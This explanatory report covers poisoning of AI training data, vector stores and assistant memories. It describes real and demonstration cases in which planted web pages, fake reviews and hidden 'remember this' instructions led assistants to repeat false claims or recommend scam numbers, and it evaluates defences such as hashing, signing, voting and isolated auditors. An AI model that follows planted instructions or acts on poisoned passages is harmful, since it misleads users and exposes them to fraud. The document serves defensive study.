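The third increase is the most worrying kind but also the smallest, and an untrained model already gave such answers 4.3% of the time. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning of small language models, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs when a developer trains a large model from scratch.

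These results show that even a stronger test than reading the tickets can miss the poison. If the shop suspected a batch of tickets, it could train a trial model on that batch alone and see how it behaved. The trial model might behave perfectly, and the backdoor would appear only after the shop trained on the batch mixed with its ordinary tickets. Similarly, in the split-knowledge attack on vector stores, a planted sentence does harm only beside a genuine one. But an employee can narrow that search to two passages, while the backdoor depends on combining the batch with thousands of clean examples, none of which matters by itself.

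### Removing a document to see what it did

These results only partly apply to a vector store, because the model reads a planted passage but does not train on it. A list of numbers in the shop's vector store, for example, should not change what the help desk tells customers about refunds. A planted passage has to state or imply something that leads to the false answer, either alone or together with other passages. Poisoned training data can lack any such content, which makes it even harder to detect by inspection.

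An employee can also remove a passage from the store, ask the question again and see within seconds whether the answer changes, a test that is rarely practical for training data. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats this kind of re-run as the reference standard for deciding whether a piece of text influenced an answer. A model's answers vary at random, so each check may take several runs. Removing one passage at a time can also mislead, because if five planted passages all give 90 days, the answer stays the same whichever one the employee removes. But five passages form only 31 possible groups, and a program could try removing each one in a few minutes.

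The same test on training data means training the model again without the document. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training an open language model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors and cost $2.75 million. At that price, testing 100 suspicious documents one at a time would cost $275 million. One run per document might not be enough, since two runs on identical data can give different models. To measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs, 50 with all the data and 50 for each example removed. Khaddaj and colleagues could train 100,000 models for their detector only because their pictures and networks were small.

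An influence function estimates how a trained model's errors would change if one training example counted for more, and it takes less computation than retraining the model. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which concerns models that summarise documents, 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples were among the 20% with the highest influence. This narrows the search, and the method then passes the selected examples to a second filter. But at that rate, in a collection of a million examples with five poisoned, the top 20% would contain four or five of the poisoned examples and about 200,000 clean ones.

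After finding poisoned data, a developer must still remove its effect from the model. Unlearning methods try to do this by adjusting the trained model, which takes far fewer resources than retraining it from scratch. According to *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "unlearning", existing methods often leave the poisoned behaviour in place.

Fully retraining a model without the known poisoned examples works only if the developer has found nearly all of them. In the image experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), retraining gave poor results when the developer had identified 80% of the poisoned examples or fewer, because the new model learned the same behaviour from the rest. In *Potion* (2024), Schoepf and Foster found that retraining removed only about 41% of the poison's effect, compared with 94% for their unlearning method, designed for cases where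 some poison remains undiscovered.

An employee at the shop can also miss some of the poison: if they delete only four of the five planted passages, the fifth may still produce the wrong answer. But they can repeat the refund question immediately, see "90 days" and keep searching, whereas the developer of a model like Olmo 3 would have to wait about two months for each new attempt.

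## Human reviewers and reports from deployed systems

An employee has to read the passages that any detector flags and decide which to delete. People also supply most of the evidence about attacks on deployed systems, because an attack usually becomes public only after somebody notices a wrong answer and reports it. Both review and reporting depend on how well people can recognise a false document, and readers who have only the text do little better than chance.

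### Readers and Wikipedia hoaxes

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) studied Wikipedia hoaxes, articles about people, things or events that don't exist. The researchers chose 64 hoaxes that had survived for at least a month and attracted at least five views a day, and 64 genuine articles created on the same days. The two groups were closely matched in length, number of links and other visible features. The researchers made 320 pairs of one hoax and one genuine article, and showed each pair to ten paid raters, who had to pick out the hoax without searching the web.

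The raters were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is comparable to an AUROC of 66%. The shop's employee has a harder task, because passages don't come in pairs with one known to be false. Even a reader who caught 66% of planted passages and suspected only 34% of clean ones would flag, on average, 3.3 of the five planted passages and about 340,000 others. One in 103,000 flagged passages would be planted, hardly better than picking at random.

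Appearance misled the raters, who tended to suspect the shorter article in a pair, although the hoax was more often the longer one. The hoaxes that fooled the most raters were typically about 2.7 times as long as those that fooled the fewest. Absurd content did help. Raters judged a hoax called "Mama Mo Yeah" correctly 96% of the time, but an article about an invented person, Tom Prescillo, only 34% of the time. A poisoned document that gives a refund period of 90 days is harder to spot in the same way, because the claim is not absurd.

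Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey of earlier research, the trusted volunteers who check new Wikipedia articles make similar mistakes and approve long hoaxes with plenty of references. In another experiment it describes, three people judged 160 genuine and fake reviews and spotted the fakes with 53.1% to 61.9% accuracy. People did better with made-up news stories (70.5%) and celebrity news (78.5%).

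Newer tests use falsehoods written by language models, but their results can be hard to apply to a vector store. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) asked people to judge 90 articles, 80 of them fake, so someone who called every article fake would have been right 89% of the time. Poison is so rare in the shop's store that someone who called every passage clean would be right 99.9995% of the time and still find none of it. The study also measured more than accuracy, because earlier work had ignored readers who were unsure of their answers. A shop employee who is unsure about a passage may well leave it in place.

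### Clues outside the text

Kumar and colleagues also gave the pairs to a classifier, which was right 86% of the time. It used visible features, such as length and links, and information that the raters did not have: how closely the pages an article linked to were linked to each other, whether other articles had mentioned its title before it existed, and what its author had previously done on Wikipedia. With visible features alone, the classifier scored 47%, about the same as guessing. This was expected, because the researchers had matched the two groups on those features, but it means the classifier's advantage came from outside the article.

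The table compares genuine articles with a larger set of 301 hoaxes that had survived and attracted readers.

| | Genuine articles | Hoaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Another article mentioned the title beforehand | 60% | 40% |
| If so, the first mention was less than an hour old | under 5% | 24% |
| The author had registered less than an hour before | about 3% | 25% |

A real subject usually gets a few mentions before anyone writes an article about it. Some hoaxers apparently know this and plant mentions themselves. Anonymous users wrote 45% of the first mentions of hoaxes and 19% of the first mentions of genuine articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of the anonymous users who first mentioned hoaxes were the hoaxers.

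*The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) found that Wikipedia hoaxes tend to link to fewer outside websites than other articles of the same age, and suggests that this is because a hoaxer would have to create pages to link to. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) compared 311 hoaxes with about 30,000 genuine articles on similar subjects and found that style and surface features were not the best predictors of a hoax.

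All these hoaxes are entire articles about invented subjects. Kumar and colleagues excluded single false facts in otherwise accurate articles because Wikipedia has no way to mark them. The shop's false refund rule is this kind of fact. Refunds are a real subject, mentioned in hundreds of places in the vector store, so checking for earlier mentions would not expose the false rule. Checking the author's history might, unless the adversary had stolen a long-serving colleague's password.

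### Planted pages that changed an assistant's answers

Several people have planted false pages on the public web to see whether AI assistants would repeat them. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published an article on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that ChatGPT and Google's search summaries were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

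The public knows about this page because Germain wrote about it. The claim is silly enough to make a reader suspicious, but the article was written in ordinary prose, and a reader could have confirmed that it was false only by checking whether the contest took place. The page also had almost no competition, because few others discuss journalists and hot dogs. A planted refund rule, by contrast, has to outrank the true one.

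Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article of her own, but the assistant still named him as champion. Germain thinks this was probably mainly because his BBC article and a few blogs had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. If he is right, publicly correcting a planted claim can help it rank.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team put out two blog posts and two research papers about it in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched it. The assistants probably found the pages by searching the web,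 not through training, because so little time had passed.

Anyone who read the papers would have seen that they were fake. At least one stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise. Some scientists cited the papers anyway, presumably without reading them, so even obvious poison can go undetected when nobody inspects it.

The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV staged a more commercial version for a consumer-rights programme in March 2026. At its request, an industry insider bought software for influencing chatbots on an ordinary shopping site and used it to promote a smartwatch that didn't exist, the Apollo-9. The software helped produce reviews by invented customers and experts. China Media Project (2026) reports that a popular chatbot recommended the watch within hours, and several did so three days later. The Star's *When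 ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that the promotional articles praised the watch's "quantum-entanglement sensors". A careful reader would have noticed that phrase, but a seller could easily leave it out. The invented reviews are more worrying, because they supply the outside support that Wikipedia hoaxes often lacked, and software can now write them cheaply.

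Criminals have used the same method. A December 2025 press release from the security company Aurascape, carried by Business Wire, describes an assistant that gave the number of a scam call centre when asked for the official Emirates reservations number. The attackers had planted such numbers on hacked government and university websites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Aurascape Researchers Expose New AI Attack*. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025) records that victims have lost money after calling fraudulent numbers shown in Google's search summaries.

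Of these cases, the phone numbers are the most like the shop's refund rule. A false number looks as plausible as a real one, so an inspector would have to check it against the airline's own website. However, Aurascape also got the same number when it asked about British Airways. A page about either airline would not look wrong by itself, but someone who compared the two might have wondered why the airlines shared a call centre.

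Other people plant false statements to protest against companies that collect text for AI. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group, r/poison, which has gained 46,000 followers since January 2026. The group once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into the AI summary of the search engine DuckDuckGo. Its members imitate the first-person accounts common on the rest of Reddit, so the style of a post would not show that it is false. The rabies claim was easy to refute only because a president's death would be widely reported.

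### False memories

Many assistants now save notes about a user and retrieve them in later conversations. Planting a false note is called memory poisoning. The notes work much like passages in a vector store, except that the assistant writes them, often from text that someone else supplied.

Microsoft (2026) looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant such notes. The prompts came from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. A typical link sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button and opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which told it to summarise a page and remember the company as a trusted source.

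Inspection works well on these links. All 50 prompts contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", and Microsoft published search queries that look for them. A prompt with different wording could get past the queries. The saved note is harder to judge than the link, because "This company is a trusted source" reads just like a preference the user asked the assistant to save. Microsoft gives no success rate and says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, so the 50 prompts count only as attempts.

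Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Forcepoint in August 2026, demonstrates memory poisoning through a web page. A travel assistant reads a page about bad weather that contains text hidden from human visitors. The text names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider and includes an instruction to remember it. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends the fake company. A person would not see the instruction when viewing the page in a browser, but would find it in the extracted text.

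This was a demonstration, not an attack, and Faizan calls it a concept. The accompanying program uses fixed rules instead of a language model to find phrases that Faizan had put in the sample page, so it illustrates the mechanism but can't show how often a real assistant would be fooled. Memory poisoning has worked in demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*.

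The program also includes a simple detector that rejects notes scoring 50 points or more. A note gets 25 points for each of four kinds of wording, such as "official" or "support", and 25 more if the user hasn't confirmed it. The shop's false refund rule would score 25 and pass, while an unconfirmed but genuine note to "contact the official support desk" would score 75 and fail. Faizan also proposes checking new notes for conflicts with existing ones, which could catch the refund rule, but the program doesn't include this check.

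Researchers at the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 attacks on assistants with memory. In some, the planted information changed the assistant's behaviour gradually, and in others it had no effect until a trigger appeared. Both kinds could look normal in a test that checked one step at a time, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*.

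Attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely, according to IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia told the magazine that most examples so far come from security researchers. Conscia would gain more from an alarming answer, so his is more credible. But Kasabji also says such an attack may leave no malware or stolen password for security tools to find, so attackers could be using it more than he knows.

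### Why few reports can mean two things

The number of reported attacks is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that somebody discovers and makes public. Ten reports could come from 20 attacks of which half were reported, or from 10,000 of which one in 1,000 was, and we can't tell from the reports alone which is closer to the truth. Poison that is hard to detect would keep the count low even if attacks were common, but a low count is not evidence of hidden attacks.

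The Wikipedia figures also leave out hoaxes that nobody has found. Of the hoaxes that editors eventually discovered, they flagged 90% within an hour of the first check, and only 1% lasted more than a year. When Kumar and colleagues ran their classifier on Wikipedia's full history, it found an article about an invented popcorn entrepreneur that had been on the site for six years and 11 months.

The known cases are also unrepresentative. The hot-dog ranking, the eye disease and the smartwatch became public because the people behind them wanted publicity, and r/poison works in the open. The scam numbers left victims who had lost money. A fraudster who extends a shop's refund period has no reason to announce it, and the shop has little reason to publicize it if it finds out. None of these cases involves a company's private vector store. Failed attempts are probably missing too, and Notopoulos's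 failed attempt is known only because she is a journalist.

Reviewers can search for attacks instead of waiting for a complaint. Carlini and colleagues did this when they looked for maliciously altered images in LAION-400M. Google searched Common Crawl for planted instructions to AI systems and got an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them articles about such attacks. Its count of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, which ran its own search, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But both were looking for instructions, so their searches would miss a poisoned page that contains none, such as one that lists a false phone number.

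Microsoft, Forcepoint and Aurascape all sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about these attacks. This may affect how they describe their findings, but it doesn't make the findings false, and anyone can check an airline's phone number. Microsoft says its cases suggest that the technique is already widespread, but doesn't say how many links it examined to find the 50 prompts.

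Incident databases can add errors. A machine-written summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50 instead of 31, apparently because the companies had 50 prompts.

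## Defences that do not depend on recognising the poison

A shop that can't tell a planted refund rule from a genuine one can still control which text enters its vector store, how soon it enters, and how much any one passage can change an answer. These controls treat all text from the same source alike, so an attacker gains nothing by writing a convincing passage. They also delay or exclude some genuine text.

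### Fingerprints of approved text

For datasets that consist of web addresses, Carlini and colleagues proposed using cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that reveal any change to a file. They suggested SHA-256, which produces a completely different 256-bit hash if even one character of the file changes. Cryptographers designed it so that nobody could feasibly make a second file that matches a given hash.

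The maintainer hashes each picture when adding it to the list and publishes the hashes with the addresses. The download program later hashes each picture it receives and discards any whose hash differs from the published one. Someone who has bought an expired domain can still serve a false picture, but a program that checks hashes will not keep it. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the requests to the domains they had bought.

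The check also discards pictures with harmless changes. For CC-3M, it would have kept only 1.1 million, or 38%, of the pictures still online in 2023. The sites had probably resized most of the others or saved them in a new format. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, so it would keep more of these pictures. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an adversary can alter a false picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so using perceptual hashes would not stop the attack.

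Few maintainers can avoid the problem by distributing the pictures themselves. The shop has much less to store, because a million passages of a few hundred words take up only a few gigabytes. It can keep a copy of each approved text and pin that version, so the help desk keeps using it until someone approves a new one.

In the earlier example, a stranger bought a manufacturer's old domain and changed a two-year warranty to five years. With pinned versions, the crawler would detect that the page's hash had changed, and the help desk would keep answering "two years". The shop could hash only the page's text, so a new layout or picture wouldn't count as a change.

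An employee still has to decide whether to accept the new version, but this is easier than judging a page by itself. Comparing the two versions shows that only the warranty length has changed, so the employee knows what to ask the manufacturer. If the employee approves the change without asking, the hash will protect the false version just as well. The hash also gives no protection if the text was already false when the shop first approved it.

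The hashes need protection too, because someone who took over the maintainer's account could replace them along with the addresses. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs of what each dataset contains, like the logs in which issuers of website security certificates record every certificate. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same list, and outsiders could look for false captions and expired addresses. A shop would not publish its private store, but it could keep the hashes on a separate system that the help desk's editors can't change.

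### Random timing and waiting periods

Hashes need an approved original, and a page that volunteers edit all day doesn't have one. For Wikipedia's snapshots, Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to the timing. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an adversary can't make a false edit just before the program arrives. They estimate the protection as follows:

1. Copying all the articles takes 24 hours, and the program reaches any given article at a random time within that period.
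2. A moderator removes a false edit after 2.5 hours on average.
3. The program copies the false version only if it arrives during those 2.5 hours, which has a probability of 2.5/24, or about 10.4%.

The protected share is therefore 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.6% (the paper gives 89.5%). The average of 2.5 hours may be slightly too low, because the same paper estimates that 10% of bad edits last more than a day, and these alone would contribute at least 2.4 hours to the average.

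The remaining 10.4% is higher than the 6.5% of edits expected to succeed against the old, predictable order, but the 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate. Under the old order, someone who knew exactly when the program would reach an article could get almost any edit into the snapshot. With random order, even perfect knowledge of the schedule would not raise the chance above about 10%. Comparing 10.4% with 6.5% doesn't show how much Wikipedia would have gained in practice.

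The calculation also assumes that the adversary doesn't restore the edit, perhaps from a new account, after a moderator removes it. Repeated attempts also increase the risk to the shop. If its crawler visits the customer wiki at a random time each day, an adversary who makes one false edit a day, each lasting an hour, has a 72% chance of getting at least one into the store within a month, unless a moderator stops them.

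The second change is to hold each snapshot before releasing it. The program copies an article, waits a day, and then applies any corrections that trusted moderators have made in the meantime. Wikipedia's volunteers undo bad edits fast enough that 50% remain after five minutes and 10% after a day. The corrections must come from trusted moderators because an adversary could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements.

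A waiting period helps only if someone notices the false edit, and both changes to the timing protect articles with few readers less well. A waiting period could work well for a busy customer wiki, where other customers may correct a false refund rule, but it does nothing for a support ticket that nobody opens again.

Waiting also makes answers out of date. If the shop cuts a price at nine in the morning, a one-day hold means the help desk will quote the old price until the next day, and a delayed safety warning could do much more harm. The shop can avoid most of this by holding only text that outsiders can write, while its own price list takes effect at once. But an adversary with a stolen staff password could then add text without delay. A trusted moderator's deletions can also take effect at once, since only new text needs to wait.

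### Who may add text, and how to undo it

Official guidance focuses more on knowing where data came from. *AI Data Security* recommends recording every change in a ledger that people can add to but not alter. It also recommends that the person responsible digitally sign the original data and each revision. An employee signs a text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. CISA's notice announcing the guidance, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), describes it as covering data used to operate AI systems as well as to train them, which includes the data in a vector store.

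The shop could require its policy team's signature on any passage the help desk uses to answer refund questions. The help desk would then ignore a false rule in a support ticket or forum comment because it lacked the signature, and nobody would have to judge whether it looked false. In its 2025 entry on vector weaknesses, OWASP similarly advises accepting data only from trusted and verified sources and keeping strict partitions between groups of users. The partitions are mainly meant to stop one group from seeing another's data, but they could also keep customers' text out of answers about policy.

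Excluding customers' text would lose useful information, because tickets and forum posts often describe repairs that no manual mentions. The shop might instead use them only for questions about faults. A planted passage could still do harm, for example by recommending a cleaning fluid that damages the machine, but it could no longer change answers about the refund period.

A signature shows who approved a statement, but not whether it is true. *AI Data Security* acknowledges this about content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. A clerk who types "90 days" by mistake will sign the mistake, and a thief with the clerk's key can sign anything. The shop could require a second employee to approve changes to prices and policies. The thief would then need to deceive that employee or steal a second key, although a busy employee might approve the change without reading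 it.

The history of changes is most useful after an attack. Suppose the shop learns on 20 June that a thief has had an employee's password since 3 June, and that the account has changed 400 passages since then. The shop can restore all 400 to their earlier versions without working out which changes the thief made. It loses the employee's honest work from those 17 days, but no planted passage survives merely because it looks genuine. But if a colleague has copied a false sentence into another page, the copy will be recorded under the colleague's name, and the shop will have to trace it separately. OWASP also recommends retrieval logs that nobody can alter, which would show which customers had received answers based on the 400 passages.

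Some of the official advice still depends on recognising poison. *AI Data Security* tells organisations to check datasets for malicious material before using them and to look for statistical anomalies. It also suggests that sudden, dramatic changes in a system's performance are more likely to come from an attack, and slow changes from ordinary shifts in the data. The false refund rule would change the answers to only one kind of question, so overall accuracy would hardly change.

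The guidance is more cautious about data collected from the open web, which has no approved original and no trusted moderator. It advises organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until there is some way to establish trust. Following this advice would protect the shop, but the help desk would lose the manufacturers' pages and product forums.

### Answering by vote

Carlini and colleagues suggest another approach for the open web, which is to trust a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. An adversary would then have to control many sites instead of one. The researchers leave the details open because the right way to count agreement depends on how a system uses the data.

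*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a method that can guarantee some answers. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, or replies that it doesn't know, and a program then combines the answers. A planted passage can control the model's answer from that passage, but it can't affect the answers from the others.

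When there is a fixed list of possible answers, the program can simply take a vote. Suppose the help desk retrieves ten genuine passages about refunds. Six lead to the answer "30 days", an old Christmas page leads to "90 days", and three don't give a period. An adversary then plants passages that all say "90 days". Each planted passage takes a place in the top ten and pushes out the genuine passage with the lowest rank. With one possible ranking, the votes would be:

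| Planted passages | Genuine passages left | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 90 days | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 30 days |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 30 days |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Tie |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 90 days |

An answer is certified if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones. With three planted passages, "30 days" leads by five votes to one among the seven genuine ones, and this lead of four is enough to certify it. With six planted passages, it leads by only three votes to one among the four genuine ones, so the planted votes can overturn it.

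The certificate means that no three planted passages could change the answer to this question, whatever they contained and however much the adversary knew about the defence. It doesn't cover a fourth planted passage, or show that "30 days" is true, because the vote would also preserve a wrong answer if the genuine passages were wrong.

The shop also can't calculate the certificate from a store that may already contain poison. Xiang and colleagues calculate it from a known correct answer and passages they treat as clean, to measure how well the defence works on a set of test questions. An employee who saw only the final vote would need a lead of more than six to be sure that three planted passages hadn't decided it, because those passages could have added three votes for the winner and pushed out three for the runner-up.

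Most questions don't have a fixed list of answers, so a program counting votes might treat "30 days" and "within a month" as different answers. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to combine free text. One collects the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages. If "30 days" appears in five answers and "90 days" in one, only "30 days" is likely to remain.

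The other way combines the model's predictions for each successive token. For every passage, the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the program adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. No probability can exceed 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to a false token's total. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the program can use the token that the model would choose without any passages.

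The main tests of RobustRAG used two small models and ten passages retrieved by Google Search for each question. With one planted passage among the ten, the method guaranteed correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers. Without an attack, it correctly answered 78–81% of the multiple-choice questions and 53–71% of the short-answer questions, about as many as an ordinary system in most cases. The guarantee therefore covered only about half of the short answers it normally got right. With five planted passages, it guaranteed no answers.

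RobustRAG's guarantee is for the worst case, and the method did better against actual attacks. One planted passage changed 37% to 97% of short answers in the undefended system, but at most 15% with RobustRAG. Answering with RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as without it.

Answering from one passage at a time would also disrupt the split-knowledge attack on the Gold scheme, because the model would never combine the planted sentence about membership with the genuine 90-day rule. But the model would also be unable to combine two genuine passages when a customer's question needed both. The shop could give the model small groups of passages instead. In one test, groups of three recovered all seven points of lost accuracy, but the number of guaranteed answers fell, because each planted passage could now corrupt a whole group.

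Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block the connections between retrieved passages inside the language model, while the question and the answer can still draw on every passage. A model normally processes each token using all the earlier ones, so a planted passage can affect how the model represents the genuine passages after it. In one test on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages, blocking these connections reduced the attack success rate from 41% to 17% when one passage was planted, but only from 52% to 39% when two were. The method gives no guarantee, and an organisation that uses a commercial model through an API can't make the change itself.

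### When the majority is wrong

Voting works only if several genuine passages answer the question. If only one passage gives the shop's refund rule, two planted passages can outvote it. The CorruptRAG experiments suggest that relevant passages are often this scarce. Xiang and colleagues accept that no method can help at this stage if planted passages outnumber the useful genuine ones, since a person who had only those passages couldn't find the right answer either.

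An adversary who supplies most of the retrieved passages wins the vote, so the shop needs to limit how many passages one source can supply. A limit of one passage per account would reduce six planted passages from one customer to a single vote, but the customer could open six accounts. A single limit on all the text that outsiders can write, such as three of the ten retrieved passages, would be safer. The vote would then give the right refund period even if all three were planted, as long as the staff's passages favoured it by more than three votes. This limit doesn't protect against a thief who writes from a staff account.

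Voting also works against correct updates. Suppose the shop extends its refund period to 60 days and publishes a new page while nine older pages still list 30. The old rule will win the vote nine to one, so the shop would have to replace all the older pages at the same time. With signatures and a record of versions, it could instead mark the new page as the official rule and answer from that page alone.

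The better defence depends on who decides the fact. The shop sets its own refund period, so one signed statement from the policy team is better evidence than any number of forum comments. Nobody at the shop decides whether a replacement battery fits a certain vacuum cleaner, so reports from several unconnected customers are useful evidence. It is hard to establish that the customers are unconnected, because one person with many accounts can look like several customers who agree.

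### Keeping untrusted text away from the final answer

RobustRAG still lets a model read each planted passage and answer from it. In a design published in May 2026, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, propose that the part of the system that writes the final answer should never read text from outside. Language models do the work in four steps:

1. An extractor reads the retrieved passages and reduces them to short claims, each with its source, such as "refund period: 90 days".
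2. An auditor, which sees only the claims, rejects those that have a large effect on the answer but little support from other documents.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. A writer composes the answer from the claims that the gate has approved.

The system was designed this way because a model can detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. An ordinary system instructed to look for contradictions between documents endorsed the false claim for 24% of questions, compared with 34% without the instruction, even though it had noted contradictions between the documents in its written reasoning.

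In a test on 50 questions from each of five collections, the full system's answers endorsed the false claim for 2.1% of questions on average, compared with 27.5% without a defence and 14.3% with RobustRAG. The result may depend heavily on the choice of questions, because on one collection the rate was 2% with one sample and 26.5% with another.

The system also declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack. It answered about 78% to 86% of the rest correctly, or about 49% of all questions, compared with 53% for the undefended system. A shop might accept this if an employee could take over the unanswered questions, but handling four in ten would be a lot of extra work. The system also took 2.2 times as long as the undefended one and cost 2.8 times as much to run.

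Most of the protection seems to come from the auditor. When Yu and colleagues removed it, the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%, although the final writer still never saw the original passages. This makes sense for a plain false statement such as "the refund period is 90 days". Separating the writer from the passages removes instructions and persuasive wording, but the statement is already a short claim, so the extractor passes it on unchanged.

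The auditor gives each claim the risk score

R = I × (1 − S),

where I measures how much the answer changes without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. It rejects claims that score above 0.65. Suppose five documents give the refund period as 30 days, one planted document gives 90, and I is 0.8 for every claim. No other document supports the false claim, so it scores 0.8 and the auditor rejects it. Four of the other five documents support each true claim, so these score 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, and pass.

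If the adversary has planted five documents and only one gives the true rule, the scores reverse, so the auditor passes the false claims and rejects the true one. In a test with planted documents that supported one another, 63.3% of the attacks got through the whole system. Passages that presented the false claim as a recent correction succeeded for 26% of questions in one collection, compared with 2% for the original attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that once an adversary controls several sources that agree, a system needs evidence from outside the store, such as signatures or a trusted reference.

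The shop can also limit the harm a wrong answer can cause. OWASP's 2026 list of software risks opens with the advice "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The list's editors recommend building the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

For refunds, the payment system could check the delivery date against a refund period stored in a separate table that the help desk can't edit. A planted passage might still persuade the help desk to promise a refund after 90 days, but the fraudster who planted it would not get the money. The help desk could also copy the refund period and the shop's telephone number from the same table instead of letting the model write them, so that honest customers get the right answer too. This works for facts that the shop can list in advance, but not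 for judgements such as which of two vacuum cleaners suits a home with pets.
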